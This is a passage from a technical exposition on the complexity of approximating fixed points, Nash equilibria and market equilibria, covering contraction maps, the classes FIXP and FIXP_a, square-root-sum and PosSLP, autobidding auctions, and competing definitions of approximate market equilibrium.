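In this argument, δ is chosen after F, so there may be no single lower bound on δ for all maps. In the squaring example with ε = 1/2, a suitable δ exists for every k, but for k = 10 it is at most 2^-512. Anderson also showed that for a certain class of smooth functions, δ shrinks only in proportion to ε. Smoothness alone does not guarantee this. Suppose that each member of a population leaves either no offspring or two, with equal probability. The chance x that one individual's descendants die out satisfies x = (1 + x²)/2, whose only solution is 1. The map x ↦ (1 + x²)/2 moves x by (1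 − x)²/2, so a point at distance 1/10 from 1 moves by 1/200, and one at distance 1/100 moves by 1/20,000.

Scarf's remark concerns black-box algorithms that must work for all maps. For Lipschitz maps, such an algorithm can find a weak approximation with finitely many evaluations, but no finite number is always enough for a strong one. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2024), in *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries*, prove the negative result even for non-expansive maps of the square, which never increase the distance between two points. No algorithm, even a randomised one, can get within 1/4 of a fixed point of every such map with a bounded expected number of evaluations.

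Their proof uses a square standing on one corner, with a thin strip across it parallel to two of its sides. The map pushes points outside the strip a short distance towards the strip's centre line. Inside the strip, it also pushes points towards one end of this line, where the only fixed point lies. A second map has the same strip but has its fixed point at the opposite end. The two maps agree everywhere outside the strip, and their fixed points are more than 1/2 apart, so no answer is within 1/4 of both.

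An algorithm must therefore evaluate the map inside the strip to learn which end is correct. Evaluations elsewhere show only on which side the strip lies, so finding it among N possible strips takes about log2 N evaluations, and N can be arbitrarily large. Weak approximation is trivial for these maps if the strip is narrow, because they move no point of the tilted square by more than half the strip's width. Chen and colleagues find a weak approximation for any non-expansive map of the k-dimensional cube with a number of evaluations proportional to k² log(1/ε).

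Anderson's δ may be impossible to compute even for a single computable map, such as Baigger's. Suppose a program could compute a suitable δ for each ε for this map. For ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a machine could check every point of a fine enough grid and keep those that the map moves by less than δ. Each point it kept would be within ε of a fixed point, and the next grid would have a suitable point close to the same fixed point. By always choosing a nearby point from the next grid, the machine would approximate one fixed point with a known error. But Baigger's map has no computable fixed point, so no such program exists.

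Practical problems fall between these two extremes. A program that solves games gets the whole payoff table, so the limits on black-box algorithms do not apply. But it must handle a family of games, so the useful question is how quickly δ can shrink as the game's description grows. In a 2007 talk, Etessami and Yannakakis conjectured that their doubly exponential gap is essentially the worst possible for Nash equilibria.

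Later work proved such bounds for trembling-hand perfect equilibria, which remain reasonable when players make mistakes with tiny probabilities. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) fixes a game and a distance, and writes Anderson's principle as a formula about real numbers in which ε is the only free variable. Eliminating the other variables, as in Tarski's method, leaves conditions on the signs of polynomials in ε. Anderson's principle guarantees that some positive ε satisfies these conditions, and the degrees and coefficients of the polynomials give an explicit value for it. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) applies this method to games in which players move in turn, and obtains a suitable ε that is at worst doubly exponentially small.

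### Contraction maps

Movement does bound distance if F is a contraction, which means that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ β|x − y| for some fixed β below 1 and all x and y. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that such a map has exactly one fixed point x*. If F moves x by at most ε, then

|x − x*| ≤ |x − F(x)| + |F(x) − F(x*)| ≤ ε + β|x − x*|.

Subtracting β|x − x*| from both sides gives |x − x*| ≤ ε/(1 − β).

For example, the function f(x) = 1/(1+x) from the introduction maps the interval from 1/2 to 1 into itself. Its slope there is at most 4/9 in absolute value, so β = 4/9 and 1/(1 − β) = 9/5. It sends 8/13 to 13/21, which is 1/273 away. The fixed point is therefore within 3/455 (about 0.0066) of 8/13. The actual distance is about 0.0026.

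The bound becomes weak as β approaches 1. Etessami and Yannakakis call a family of maps polynomially contracting if 1 − β is at least 2^-q, where q is polynomial in the input size. A strong approximation then requires a smaller tolerance, but specifying it takes only polynomially many extra bits. If the maps are also polynomially computable, strong approximation is in PPAD. This applies to the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, in which two players' choices affect both their immediate payoffs and the random move to the next state.

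Simple stochastic games, a special case, show why the extra precision matters. A token moves through a network. At some nodes one of two players chooses the next node, and at others chance does. One player tries to bring the token to a goal, and the other tries to stop it. The probability that the token reaches the goal under best play comes from the fixed point of a map that may be only barely contracting. Etessami and Yannakakis note that weak approximations for these games are quick to find when ε is constant or shrinks like a power of 1/n, but such approximations do not give even a rough estimate of the probability. In their talk, they also pointed out a gap in an earlier proof that these games are in PPAD, related to overlooking the difference between weak and strong approximation.

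Repeatedly applying a contraction with factor β may take about log(1/ε)/(1 − β) steps to get close to its fixed point. If 1 − β is 2^-100, this is over 10^30 steps. The 2024 algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids this dependence on β for weak approximation in the k-dimensional cube. A strong approximation takes a number of evaluations proportional to k² log(1/(ε(1 − β))), which is polynomial even when 1 − β is exponentially small.

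The algorithm keeps a list of grid points that could be close to the fixed point. Each evaluation of F either finds a good enough approximation or rules out several pyramid-shaped regions that meet at the evaluated point. In one dimension the regions are the two sides of the point, and the method amounts to binary search. In k dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove that there is always a point where every possible answer rules out at least a fraction 1/(2k) of the candidates, so the algorithm needs few evaluations. Their proof that this point exists uses Brouwer's theorem, which gives no way to find it, so the algorithm searches for it by brute force.

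*A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) improves the running time by showing that a known algorithm for non-expansive maps can replace the brute-force search. The algorithm applies because the map whose fixed points are the balanced points is itself non-expansive. The paper also shows how to split the coordinates into two groups. An outer algorithm chooses values for one group, and an inner algorithm holds those values fixed while it finds a weak approximation for the other group. The inner answers have to be consistent with one another, so the inner algorithm searches only within a box that the earlier answers determine.

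Using a preliminary version of this decomposition, Feodorov and Haslebacher found the first algorithm for contractions under this distance measure whose running time is subexponential in k. It runs in time (k log(1/ε)) raised to a power proportional to √k. The algorithm also gives the first deterministic subexponential-time algorithm for simple stochastic games. No polynomial-time algorithm is known. *Query-Efficient Fixpoints of ℓp-Contractions* (2025) notes that one would also solve ARRIVAL, a problem about whether a toy train following fixed switching rules reaches its destination, in polynomial time.

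The choice of distance affects running time. For contractions in straight-line distance, polynomial-time algorithms have existed since the 1990s. *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that polynomially many function evaluations are enough for a family of distance measures that includes both straight-line distance and the largest difference in any coordinate.

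### Recovering exact fractions and binary digits

A strong approximation can even lead to the exact solution if that solution is known to be a fraction with denominator at most D. Two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/D² apart, so if the approximation's error is below 1/(2D²), only one of them is that close to it. The continued-fraction method finds this fraction quickly.

For example, good 1 in Ye's pairing economy costs 7/23. Suppose we know only that the price is within 0.0001 of 0.3043 and that its denominator is at most 30. Dividing 10,000 by 3,043 gives 3 with remainder 871. Dividing 3,043 by 871 gives 3 with remainder 430, and dividing 871 by 430 gives 2 with remainder 11. The quotients 3, 3 and 2 lead to

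1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/2)) = 7/23.

The next quotient, 39, would give a denominator of 907, so 7/23 is the answer. Etessami and Yannakakis use the same method when every solution has at most q bits per coordinate, where q is polynomial in the input size. An error of 2^-3q is then small enough for the method to work, so a polynomial-time algorithm for strong approximation also gives exact solutions in polynomial time.

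A weak approximation is not enough for this, because the nearest short fraction may not be a fixed point. The method also requires a rational solution, and *Monotone Contractions* (2024) notes that even a contraction can have an irrational fixed point.

Even a strong approximation may not settle a number's first binary digit when the number is near 1/2, the problem described in the introduction. If we add a coordinate z to the squaring map with k = 10, and the new map sends z to (1 − y_10)/2, then z is 1/2 − 2^-513 at the fixed point and its first binary digit is 0. If the map instead sends z to (1 + y_10)/2, then z is 1/2 + 2^-513 at the fixed point and its first digit is 1. For ε = 2^-500, z = 1/2 is an acceptable approximation in both cases.

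Etessami and Yannakakis treat approximating a solution, computing its first digits and comparing it with a given fraction as separate problems. The first n binary digits always give an approximation within 2^-n, but they may not be enough to compare the solution with a fraction. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101..., so if a price is exactly 1/3, any finite number of its digits also fits prices slightly above and below 1/3.

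## How hard it is to approximate an exact equilibrium

An algorithm that could find every probability in a three-player equilibrium to within 0.49 could also be used to solve two older problems about comparing numbers. Etessami and Yannakakis proved this by constructing games whose only equilibrium depends on the result of such a comparison, and they did the same for economies. Strong approximation is hard in these cases because two numbers can be extremely close without being equal.

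### Comparing numbers that nearly tie

The *square-root-sum problem* is to decide, for positive whole numbers d_1, ..., d_n and k, whether √d_1 + ... + √d_n is at most k. It comes up when programs compare distances, for example to decide whether a route through given points on a map is shorter than some limit. In economy C, the problem is to decide whether the ticket costs at most k.

A machine can approximate the sum quickly by computing each root. But √999,999 + √1,000,001 is less than 2,000 by only about 2.5 · 10^-10, so a program that rounds the sum to nine decimal places gets exactly 2,000. In *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*, Elder (2026) explains that exact ties are easy to detect, because the sum can be a whole number only if every d_i is a perfect square. If there is no tie, computing enough digits will show which side is larger, but it is not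 clear how many digits that takes.

When d_1, ..., d_n are distinct primes, a short argument limits how close the sum of their square roots, S, can be to a whole number k. The product of the 2^n numbers k ± √d_1 ± ... ± √d_n is the value at k of the polynomial for economy C's ticket price. This value is a whole number, and it is not zero because the polynomial has no whole-number root. One of the factors is k − S, and none is larger than k + S in absolute value, so k and S differ by at least 1/(k + S)^(2^n − 1).

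For the first 30 primes, S is about 201.9, and a program can quickly verify that it is below 202. However, the general argument guarantees a correct comparison only if S is computed to about nine billion binary digits. Nobody has proved that polynomially many digits are always enough. Elder notes that an explicit polynomial bound would give a polynomial-time algorithm.

*PosSLP* is a similar problem about whole numbers. The input is a short program that starts with 0 and 1 and at each step adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. The task is to decide whether the last result is positive. Suppose the program computes M by starting with 2 and squaring forty times, then computes (M + 1)² − M(M + 2). The two terms have more than two trillion bits each and differ by 1. Algebra shows immediately that the result is positive in this case, but no such shortcut is known in general.

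Testing whether the result is exactly zero is easier. A randomised program can carry out all the steps while keeping only the remainders after division by a random prime. A nonzero remainder proves that the result is not zero, but it does not show whether the result is positive or negative.

PosSLP is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem. Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits of a root at each step, so a short arithmetic program can compute exponentially many digits. A PosSLP solver can then compare the sum of the roots with the target number. Etessami and Yannakakis consider it reasonable to conjecture that PosSLP is not in NP, which would mean that some of its "yes" answers have no short, quickly checkable proof.

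### Turning a small difference into a large one

A simple Brouwer map shows how a fixed point can depend on such a comparison. Let R be a whole number with R² at least as large as every d_i, and consider a map of the cube [0,1]^(n+1) with coordinates x_1, ..., x_n and q. It sends

- x_i to x_i + (d_i/R² − x_i²)/2 for each i,
- q to min(1, max(0, q + x_1 + ... + x_n − k/R)).

At a fixed point, x_i² must equal d_i/R², so x_i = √d_i/R. The map therefore adds (S − k)/R to q and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The only fixed point has q = 1 if S > k and q = 0 if S < k. A program can rule out S = k in advance, so any strong approximation with an error below 1/2 decides the square-root-sum problem.

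With the two roots above, k = 2,000 and R = 1,001, the only fixed point has q = 0. But if the x_i are correct and q = 1, the map lowers q by only about 2.5 · 10^-13, so a weak approximation with any larger tolerance can give the wrong answer.

### Games and economies with a single equilibrium

In a game, the players' probabilities have to carry out the calculation. Etessami and Yannakakis use a three-player game by Bubelis for each step. Let player 1 choose action 0 with probability ξ and action 1 otherwise. The payoffs of players 2 and 3 are such that, in equilibrium, player 2 chooses between two actions in the ratio ξ to 1. Player 1 gets nothing from action 0. From action 1, player 1 gets c_0 or c_1, depending on player 2's choice, so the expected payoff of action 1 is

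(c_0 ξ + c_1)/(ξ + 1).

Suppose c_1 is negative and c_0 + c_1 is positive. If the expected payoff were positive, player 1 would always choose action 1, so ξ would be 0 and the payoff would be c_1, which is negative. If the expected payoff were negative, ξ would be 1 and the payoff would be (c_0 + c_1)/2, which is positive. The expected payoff must therefore be zero, and ξ = −c_1/c_0.

The game can now do arithmetic with probabilities a and b from earlier steps. Setting c_0 = 1 and c_1 = −(a + b) gives their sum, and setting c_0 = b and c_1 = −a gives the quotient a/b. For the product, player 1 loses 1 only when two other players choose the actions with probabilities a and b, which happens with probability ab. The same method gives square roots if player 2 has three actions, played in the ratio ξ² : ξ : 1. Unlike Datta's game for 2x² = 1, this construction has no unwanted equilibria.

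The arithmetic program first needs some changes because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Doubling its result and subtracting 1 makes the result nonzero without changing the sign of a positive or negative result. Writing every number as a difference of two nonnegative numbers turns the question into whether a number P is larger than a number Q, both computed without subtraction. The program then multiplies every value by a tiny factor t = 2^-(2^d), which it computes by squaring 1/2 d times. A sum of scaled values still has the factor t, but a product has the factor t², so the program divides each product by t.

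Combining the games for all the steps takes ten players, and another construction by Bubelis reduces the number to three. In the only equilibrium, player 1 chooses two particular actions with probabilities proportional to P and Q. The guessing player from the previous section, added as a fourth player, guesses the first action with probability 1 if P is larger and 0 if Q is larger, however small the difference. In a version with three players, that probability is either 0 or at least 1 − 2^-q, where q can be any polynomial in the size of the game.

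One might hope that the difficulty lies in finding out which actions the players use, as in two-player games. Etessami and Yannakakis rule this out with three-player games in which every action has a positive probability in the only equilibrium. Let u and v be the scaled values tP and tQ, which differ by at least t. The game computes

(u + t² − min(u, v)) / (|u − v| + 2t²),

which is above 1 − t if u is larger and below t if v is larger. Deciding whether a certain probability is close to 0 or close to 1 is still as hard as PosSLP, even though we know from the start which actions the players use. Computing a chosen binary digit of an equilibrium probability can be harder still. If the input gives the digit's position in binary, the task is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

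The construction for markets has one good for each action in such a game. It divides the prices of each player's goods by their total to get probabilities, applies Nash's map and converts the result back into prices. Player 1's goods get almost all of the total price, so the price of each of them is close to 0 or 1 whenever the probability of its action is. The formula z(p) = f(p) − λ(p) · p from the introduction then turns this price map into excess demands. This economy has a single equilibrium, in which the price of a particular one of player 1's goods is almost 0 or almost 1 depending on the answer to PosSLP. Estimating that price with any fixed error below 1/2 is therefore enough to solve PosSLP.

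### The classes FIXP and FIXP_a

These results show that strong approximation is at least as hard as two particular problems. To describe its difficulty more exactly, Etessami and Yannakakis defined the class FIXP. For each input, a problem in its basic form has

- a bounded region given by linear inequalities with rational coefficients,
- an algebraic circuit that maps this region continuously into itself, using +, −, ×, /, max and min with rational constants and never dividing by zero.

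A program must be able to construct both in polynomial time, and the solutions are the fixed points of the map. FIXP also includes every problem that reduces to one of this form. In such a reduction, each number x_i in the original solution must equal a_i y_j + b_i, where y_j is a single coordinate of the fixed point and a_i and b_i are rational numbers that a program can compute quickly. An approximation of y_j therefore gives an approximation of x_i, with the error multiplied by |a_i|.

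FIXP_a is the class of the corresponding strong approximation problems, whose inputs also include the tolerance ε, written in binary.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete, and approximating one in distance is FIXP_a-complete. Membership follows from Nash's map, which uses only arithmetic and max. The hardness proof uses the games above to simulate the circuit, with the same probabilities representing both its inputs and its outputs. In equilibrium, the outputs therefore equal the inputs, so they form a fixed point.

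Finding equilibrium prices is also FIXP-complete when algebraic circuits or formulas give the excess demands. The price map from the introduction shows membership in FIXP, and the formula for z(p) shows hardness by turning any map on the price simplex into such an economy.

The original definition also allowed roots, but leaving them out does not change the class, because the Nash problem is complete and Nash's map has no roots. Division is also unnecessary, since a map without division has the same fixed points as Nash's map. This map adds each action's expected payoff to its probability. It then subtracts the same amount t from all of a player's results and replaces negative numbers with zero, choosing t so that the new probabilities add up to 1. For example, if a player uses two actions equally often and their expected payoffs are 0.6 and 0.2, the results are 1.1 and 0.7. Subtracting t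 = 0.4 gives the new probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

At a fixed point, every action in use has a payoff of t and no other action has a higher payoff, so the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium. A circuit can find t by sorting the results. For each number l, it adds up the l largest results, subtracts 1 and multiplies by the constant 1/l. The largest of these values is t.

### Why piecewise-linear maps are easier

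In a two-player game, each action's expected payoff is linear in the other player's probabilities, so the map just described is piecewise linear. Etessami and Yannakakis call the corresponding part of FIXP Linear-FIXP. Its circuits may add, take maxima and multiply by rational constants, but not multiply or divide one computed quantity by another. Linear-FIXP equals PPAD, the class of path-following problems, so for these maps an exact fixed point is no harder to find than a weak approximation.

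To find an exact fixed point, an algorithm first finds a weak ε-approximate one for a very small ε. This point lies in a region where the map is linear. The algorithm then looks for the point in that region, including its boundary, that the map moves least. This is a linear program, so, as with two-player games in the previous section, the smallest movement is either zero or at least 2^-m, where m is polynomial in the input size. If ε is below 2^-m, the smallest movement must be zero, and the linear program returns an exact fixed point.

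Conversely, the maps in Papadimitriou's proof that approximate Brouwer is PPAD-complete interpolate linearly between grid points, so Linear-FIXP circuits can represent them. The first argument fails if a circuit can multiply two computed quantities, because the smallest positive movement can then be as small as the numbers produced by repeated squaring.

### Exact equilibria for traders with utilities

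The hard economies so far have been defined by formulas for excess demand, without explicit traders. Garg, Mehta and colleagues convert polynomial equations into markets with explicit traders. The equilibrium conditions of a three-player game are polynomial conditions on bounded unknowns, so a market can encode them. Finding an exact market equilibrium is therefore FIXP-hard even if every trader wants goods in fixed proportions, as in economy B.

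In the other direction, Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2021) proved in *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* that finding exact equilibria is in FIXP for Arrow-Debreu markets with general concave utilities, including markets with firms. Their proof follows Arrow and Debreu's existence proof, in which traders maximise utility and firms maximise profit. For each of these choices, the circuit uses the more general version of the linear gate described earlier, which can also multiply unknowns.

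This gate needs the slope of each utility function, so it can't handle the utility √x + √y in economy A, because the slope of √x is infinite at x = 0. That utility belongs to an important family with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). When the relative price of good 1 rises by 1%, both traders in economy A reduce the ratio of good 1 to good 2 they demand by about 2%, whatever the initial prices. Other work has placed CES exchange markets in FIXP, but *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, November 2026) lists their FIXP-hardness as an open question. Finding an exact CES equilibrium might therefore be easier than finding an exact Nash equilibrium.

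### Auctions with automated bidding

Advertisers often let software bid for them within a budget. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Under *throttling*, the software keeps an advertiser's bids fixed and enters each of its auctions with the same probability. In equilibrium, each advertiser's expected payment is at most its budget, and an advertiser whose expected payment is below its budget enters every auction.

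A small example has an irrational equilibrium. Advertisers A, B and C each have a budget of 1 and bid on four items:

| Item | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 4 | – | 2 | 1 |

C wins only when no one else bids, so C never pays anything and always takes part. When A takes part, A pays 1 for item 1 and another 1 for item 2 if B also takes part. If A and B take part with probabilities a and b, A's budget requires a(1 + b) = 1, and B's requires b(1 + a) = 1. Subtracting the equations gives a = b, so a = 1/(1 + a), and both probabilities are (√5 − 1)/2. This is the fixed point of the function 1/(1+x) from the introduction.

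Shimizu shows that this function is powerful enough to produce all of FIXP. Finding values between 0 and 1 that satisfy a system of equations is FIXP-complete even if the right side of every equation is either 1/(1+u) or min(1, 2 − u − v), where u and v are other values in the system. Reciprocals can replace multiplication because

1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x).

Taking the reciprocal of this difference and subtracting x gives x², and xy is half of (x + y)² − x² − y².

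Shimizu used such equations to prove that finding an exact throttling equilibrium is FIXP-complete, even if each item has at most three positive bids. The same holds for two models of *pacing*, in which the software multiplies all of an advertiser's values by one factor to get the bids. In one model, an advertiser's total payment cannot exceed the total value of what it wins. In the other, sellers with budgets compete for places in a list of search results.

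A second paper from the same month, *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* by Huang, Liu and Yan (2026), proves completeness for these models. It also proves completeness for search-result auctions in which payments may not exceed value, a case Shimizu left open. For throttling and for pacing in separate auctions, the problem stays hard even when each bidder is interested in at most four items and all bids or values come from a fixed finite list. The paper also shows that finding factors or participation probabilities within a given distance of an exact equilibrium is FIXP_a-complete.

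The kind of financial limit bidders face can determine the complexity class of finding an exact equilibrium. When bidders in separate second-price auctions pace their bids to stay within budgets, a rational equilibrium always exists, and finding one exactly is PPAD-complete. If the limit is instead that a bidder's payments may not exceed the value they receive, the equilibria can be irrational, and finding one exactly is FIXP-complete.

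### From polynomial space to the counting hierarchy

The *existential theory of the reals* is the set of true statements of the form "there are real numbers that satisfy this condition", where the condition combines polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or" and "not". The class ∃ℝ contains all problems that reduce to deciding whether a statement of this form is true. Schaefer and Štefankovič proved that yes-or-no versions of fixed-point and Nash equilibrium problems are complete for ∃ℝ.

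A question such as "does this map have a fixed point with x_1 ≤ 1/2?" has this form. The translation has one unknown for every step of the circuit. For a step g = max(a, b), the conditions are g ≥ a, g ≥ b and (g − a)(g − b) = 0. Further equations set the outputs equal to the inputs. In 1988 John Canny showed how to decide such statements in polynomial space, meaning a polynomial amount of memory but possibly exponential time. Etessami and Yannakakis used this method to approximate fixed points in polynomial space, and in 2010 they knew of no better general bound.

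The counting hierarchy is contained in polynomial space and may be smaller. Its first level, PP, consists of questions about whether more than half of all strings of a certain length pass a polynomial-time test. One example is whether more than half of the possible true-or-false assignments to a formula's variables make it true. At each higher level, the test can also use answers to questions from the level below, getting each answer in one step. The hierarchy consists of all these levels together. Polynomial space is enough for every level because a machine can count passing strings one at a time and reuse its memory.

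In June 2026, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed as open whether the counting hierarchy contains ∃ℝ. A proof dated 29 September settled the question by placing ∃ℝ in the hierarchy's fourth level. ChatGPT wrote almost all of this proof, which Meiburg (2026) posted as *∃ℝ ⊂ CH*. On 6 October, OpenAI released a very similar AI-written proof that places ∃ℝ in the 26th level.

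The basic version of Meiburg's posted proof turns the equations into a single function that is never negative and is zero exactly at their solutions. A slightly modified version of this function has at most 5^n critical points, counting complex ones, where n is the number of unknowns. The equations have a real solution exactly when the original function is below a certain tiny threshold at one of the modified function's real critical points. There are too many of these points to list, but individual bits of huge numbers that describe all of them together can be computed within the counting hierarchy.

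The algorithm then assigns each critical point a test value that is negative only at the real points it is searching for (the target points). Non-real points come in pairs with test values a + bi and a − bi, whose product a² + b² is never negative. If no test value is zero, the product of all of them is negative exactly when the number of target points is odd. The proof handles zero values separately. If there are target points, a short list of extra conditions can single out one of them, so the algorithm guesses such a list and checks whether the product is negative.

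We can infer what the new theorem means for strong approximation by combining it with Etessami and Yannakakis's search. Suppose a FIXP map acts on the unit cube, which contains a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The search checks whether there is a fixed point with x_1 ≤ 1/2. If there is, it keeps that half of the cube, and otherwise it keeps the other half. It then halves the remaining box along x_2 in the same way, and continues cycling through the coordinates until no side is longer than ε. The box always contains a fixed point, so its centre is then within ε/2 of that point.

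For economy B, we can search for the equilibrium price q of good 2, which satisfies q² + 2q − 1 = 0. The answers to "q ≤ 1/2?", "q ≤ 1/4?", "q ≤ 3/8?" and "q ≤ 7/16?" are yes, no, no and yes, so q lies between 3/8 and 7/16. The midpoint, 13/32, is within 1/32 of the exact price, √2 − 1. With several coordinates, each question has to include all the limits already found. If a map had the fixed points (0, 1) and (1, 0), separate searches would find the smallest value of each coordinate and return a point close to (0, 0), which is not near either fixed point.

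Approximating a fixed point of a map with 32 coordinates to within 2^-20 takes 640 questions. In general, the number of questions is proportional to the number of coordinates times log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerance, and this is polynomial in the input size. Each question is in ∃ℝ and therefore in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. A polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for that level can thus solve every problem in FIXP_a, including strong approximation of three-player equilibria and of equilibrium prices when excess demand is algebraic. If any of these problems were PSPACE-hard, the counting hierarchy would equal PSPACE, which seems unlikely.

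This is still far from a practical algorithm, since nobody knows how to answer even PP questions in polynomial time. Meiburg's paper also lowers the bound for PosSLP and the square-root-sum problem from the fourth level of the hierarchy to the second. On 25 November 2026, Elder still called it a longstanding open question whether the square-root-sum problem can be solved in polynomial time.

One day earlier, OpenAI had released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, in which the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the length of the input numbers. Elder explains why it does not settle the question. The sum of the roots is at most k exactly when there are nonnegative numbers x_i with x_i² ≥ d_i that add up to at most k. The conditions x_i² ≥ d_i are not linear, and replacing them with x_i ≥ √d_i would put the irrational roots into the input. An extension of the algorithm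 can handle one such quadratic condition, but the problem generally needs one for each root.

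## What counts as an approximate market equilibrium

A strong approximation is a set of prices close to those of an exact equilibrium. Most research on computing market equilibria instead defines an approximate equilibrium as prices and bundles that almost meet the equilibrium conditions. These conditions are that every trader gets a best affordable bundle and that demand equals supply for every good with a positive price. A definition can relax either condition or both, and prices that are a good approximation under one definition can be a poor one under another.

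### Definitions and error measures

Four definitions are useful here:

- *Nearby prices*: scaled to add up to 1, the prices differ from those of some exact equilibrium by at most ε.
- *Approximate clearing*: every trader gets an exactly optimal bundle, and the total demand for each good differs from its supply by at most a fraction ε of that supply.
- *Approximately optimal bundles*: every market clears exactly, and every trader gets an affordable bundle with at least 1 − δ times the utility of their best affordable one.
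- *Both relaxed*: markets clear to within ε, and bundles are optimal to within δ.

In *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (2009), Chen, Dai and colleagues use approximate clearing and credit Scarf with the general approach of relaxing the equilibrium conditions. In *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026), Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues use the combined version, which includes the two previous versions as the cases δ = 0 and ε = 0.

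In economy A, the exact price ratio r is √2. Suppose a program prints r = 17/12 instead, which is too high by about 0.0025. The excess demand is then −1/493 for good 1 and 1/348 for good 2. The supply is one unit of good 1 and two units of good 2, so the mismatches are 1/493 and 1/696 of the respective supplies.

| Definition | Error measure | Error at r = 17/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby prices | Largest difference between scaled prices | 0.00042 |
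| Approximate clearing | Largest mismatch as a fraction of supply | 1/493 ≈ 0.0020 |
| Approximately optimal bundles | Largest fraction of utility lost | 0.0000011 |

The last error is so small because a trader can absorb the mismatch with almost no loss of utility. At these prices, the second trader's best bundle is 288/493 units of good 1 and 34/29 of good 2. To clear both markets, this trader takes the leftover 1/493 of a unit of good 1 and gives up 1/348 of a unit of good 2. The two amounts cost the same, since 17/12 × 1/493 = 1/348, so the new bundle is still affordable. Near a best bundle, a small swap of equal value hardly changes utility, and this one lowers it by about 1.1 parts per million.

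With a tolerance of 1/1000, the ratio 17/12 passes the tests for nearby prices and approximately optimal bundles but fails the test for approximate clearing. With a tolerance of 1/400, it passes all three. It qualifies under the combined definition if either ε is at least 1/493 or δ is at least 1.1 millionths.

These results depend on what ε limits. If ε limited the mismatch in units of the good instead of as a fraction of supply, good 2 would fail at ε = 1/400, because its mismatch of 1/348 is larger. If ε limited the error in the price ratio, 17/12 would fail at ε = 1/1000.

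The fraction of utility lost also depends on how we write the utility function. The functions √x + √y and (√x + √y)² rank all bundles in the same order, so they describe the same trader, but the loss is about twice as large with the second. The second has a clearer economic meaning because doubling a trader's income doubles their utility, so losing 2.1 millionths of utility is like losing 2.1 millionths of income.

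### Where the definitions disagree

Prices can be very close to an equilibrium while demand is far from supply. Suppose two traders both have utility x + y, where x and y are the amounts of goods 1 and 2. One owns a unit of good 1 and the other a unit of good 2. At equilibrium the goods cost the same. If good 1 costs 1.001 and good 2 costs 1, both traders want only good 2. Together they demand 2.001 units of it, but only one exists. The gap between supply and demand is about 100% of the supply for each good.

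The same prices easily pass the test for approximately optimal bundles. If both traders keep what they own, the markets clear exactly. The owner of good 1 gets a utility of 1 instead of 1.001, and the owner of good 2 loses nothing.

Conversely, markets can almost clear at prices far from the equilibrium. Suppose the apple and bread owners from the introduction trade very little. The apple owner spends a millionth of her income on bread, and the bread owner spends a thousandth of his on apples. The markets clear when these two amounts are equal, so a ton of apples must cost 1,000 times as much as a ton of bread.

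At equal prices, the excess demand for apples is 1/1,000 − 1/1,000,000 of a ton, or about one kilogram, and the excess supply of bread is the same. Both markets clear to within 0.1%, but the price ratio is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Scaled to add up to 1, the prices are (1/2, 1/2) instead of about (0.999, 0.001).

Excess demand is much more sensitive to prices in economy A than in the apple and bread economy. Near the equilibrium of economy A, raising the price ratio by 0.001 lowers the excess demand for good 1 by about 0.0008 units, so a small excess demand indicates a small price error. In the apple and bread economy, raising the ratio from 1,000 to 1,001 lowers the excess demand for apples by only about a billionth of a ton.

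### Exactly optimal bundles and markets that almost clear

Markets with separable piecewise-linear concave utilities have exact rational equilibria under mild conditions, so irrational numbers cannot be what makes them hard to solve. Chen and colleagues proved in 2009 that finding an approximate equilibrium in these markets is PPAD-complete when the clearing error must be at most n^-13, where n is the number of goods. This holds even if each utility term has at most two linear pieces and each trader owns at most 23 goods and wants at most 23. With one piece per term, the utilities are linear and polynomial-time algorithms exist.

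The proof starts with a market whose prices can vary within fixed limits. For every ordered pair of goods i and j, one trader owns 1/n of a unit of good i and gets two units of utility from each unit of good i and one from each unit of good j. As long as no good costs more than twice as much as another, no trader can do better than by keeping what they own. If the most expensive good costs more than twice as much as the cheapest, some of its owners sell it and nobody else buys it, so part of the supply goes unsold. So if the cheapest good costs 1, every equilibrium price is between 1 and 2, and a price of 1.3 can represent the number 0.3.

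Chen and colleagues then add traders with tiny endowments whose demands push these prices up or down. This forces the numbers represented by the prices, once rescaled, to form an approximate Nash equilibrium of a given two-player game. Some of these traders own only n^-12 units of a good. A larger clearing error could outweigh their effect, which is why the proof needs such a small tolerance.

In *Spending is not Easier than Trading* (2009), Chen and Teng proved the corresponding result for Fisher markets with an error of n^-21. In a Fisher market, buyers start with fixed amounts of money instead of goods. Vazirani and Yannakakis independently proved that finding equilibria in Fisher markets with these utilities is PPAD-complete.

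With 100 goods, n^-13 is 10^-26 and n^-21 is 10^-42, far below any error that would matter in trade. The theorems rule out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in both the market size and 1/ε, unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. They do not rule out a fast algorithm for an error of 1%.

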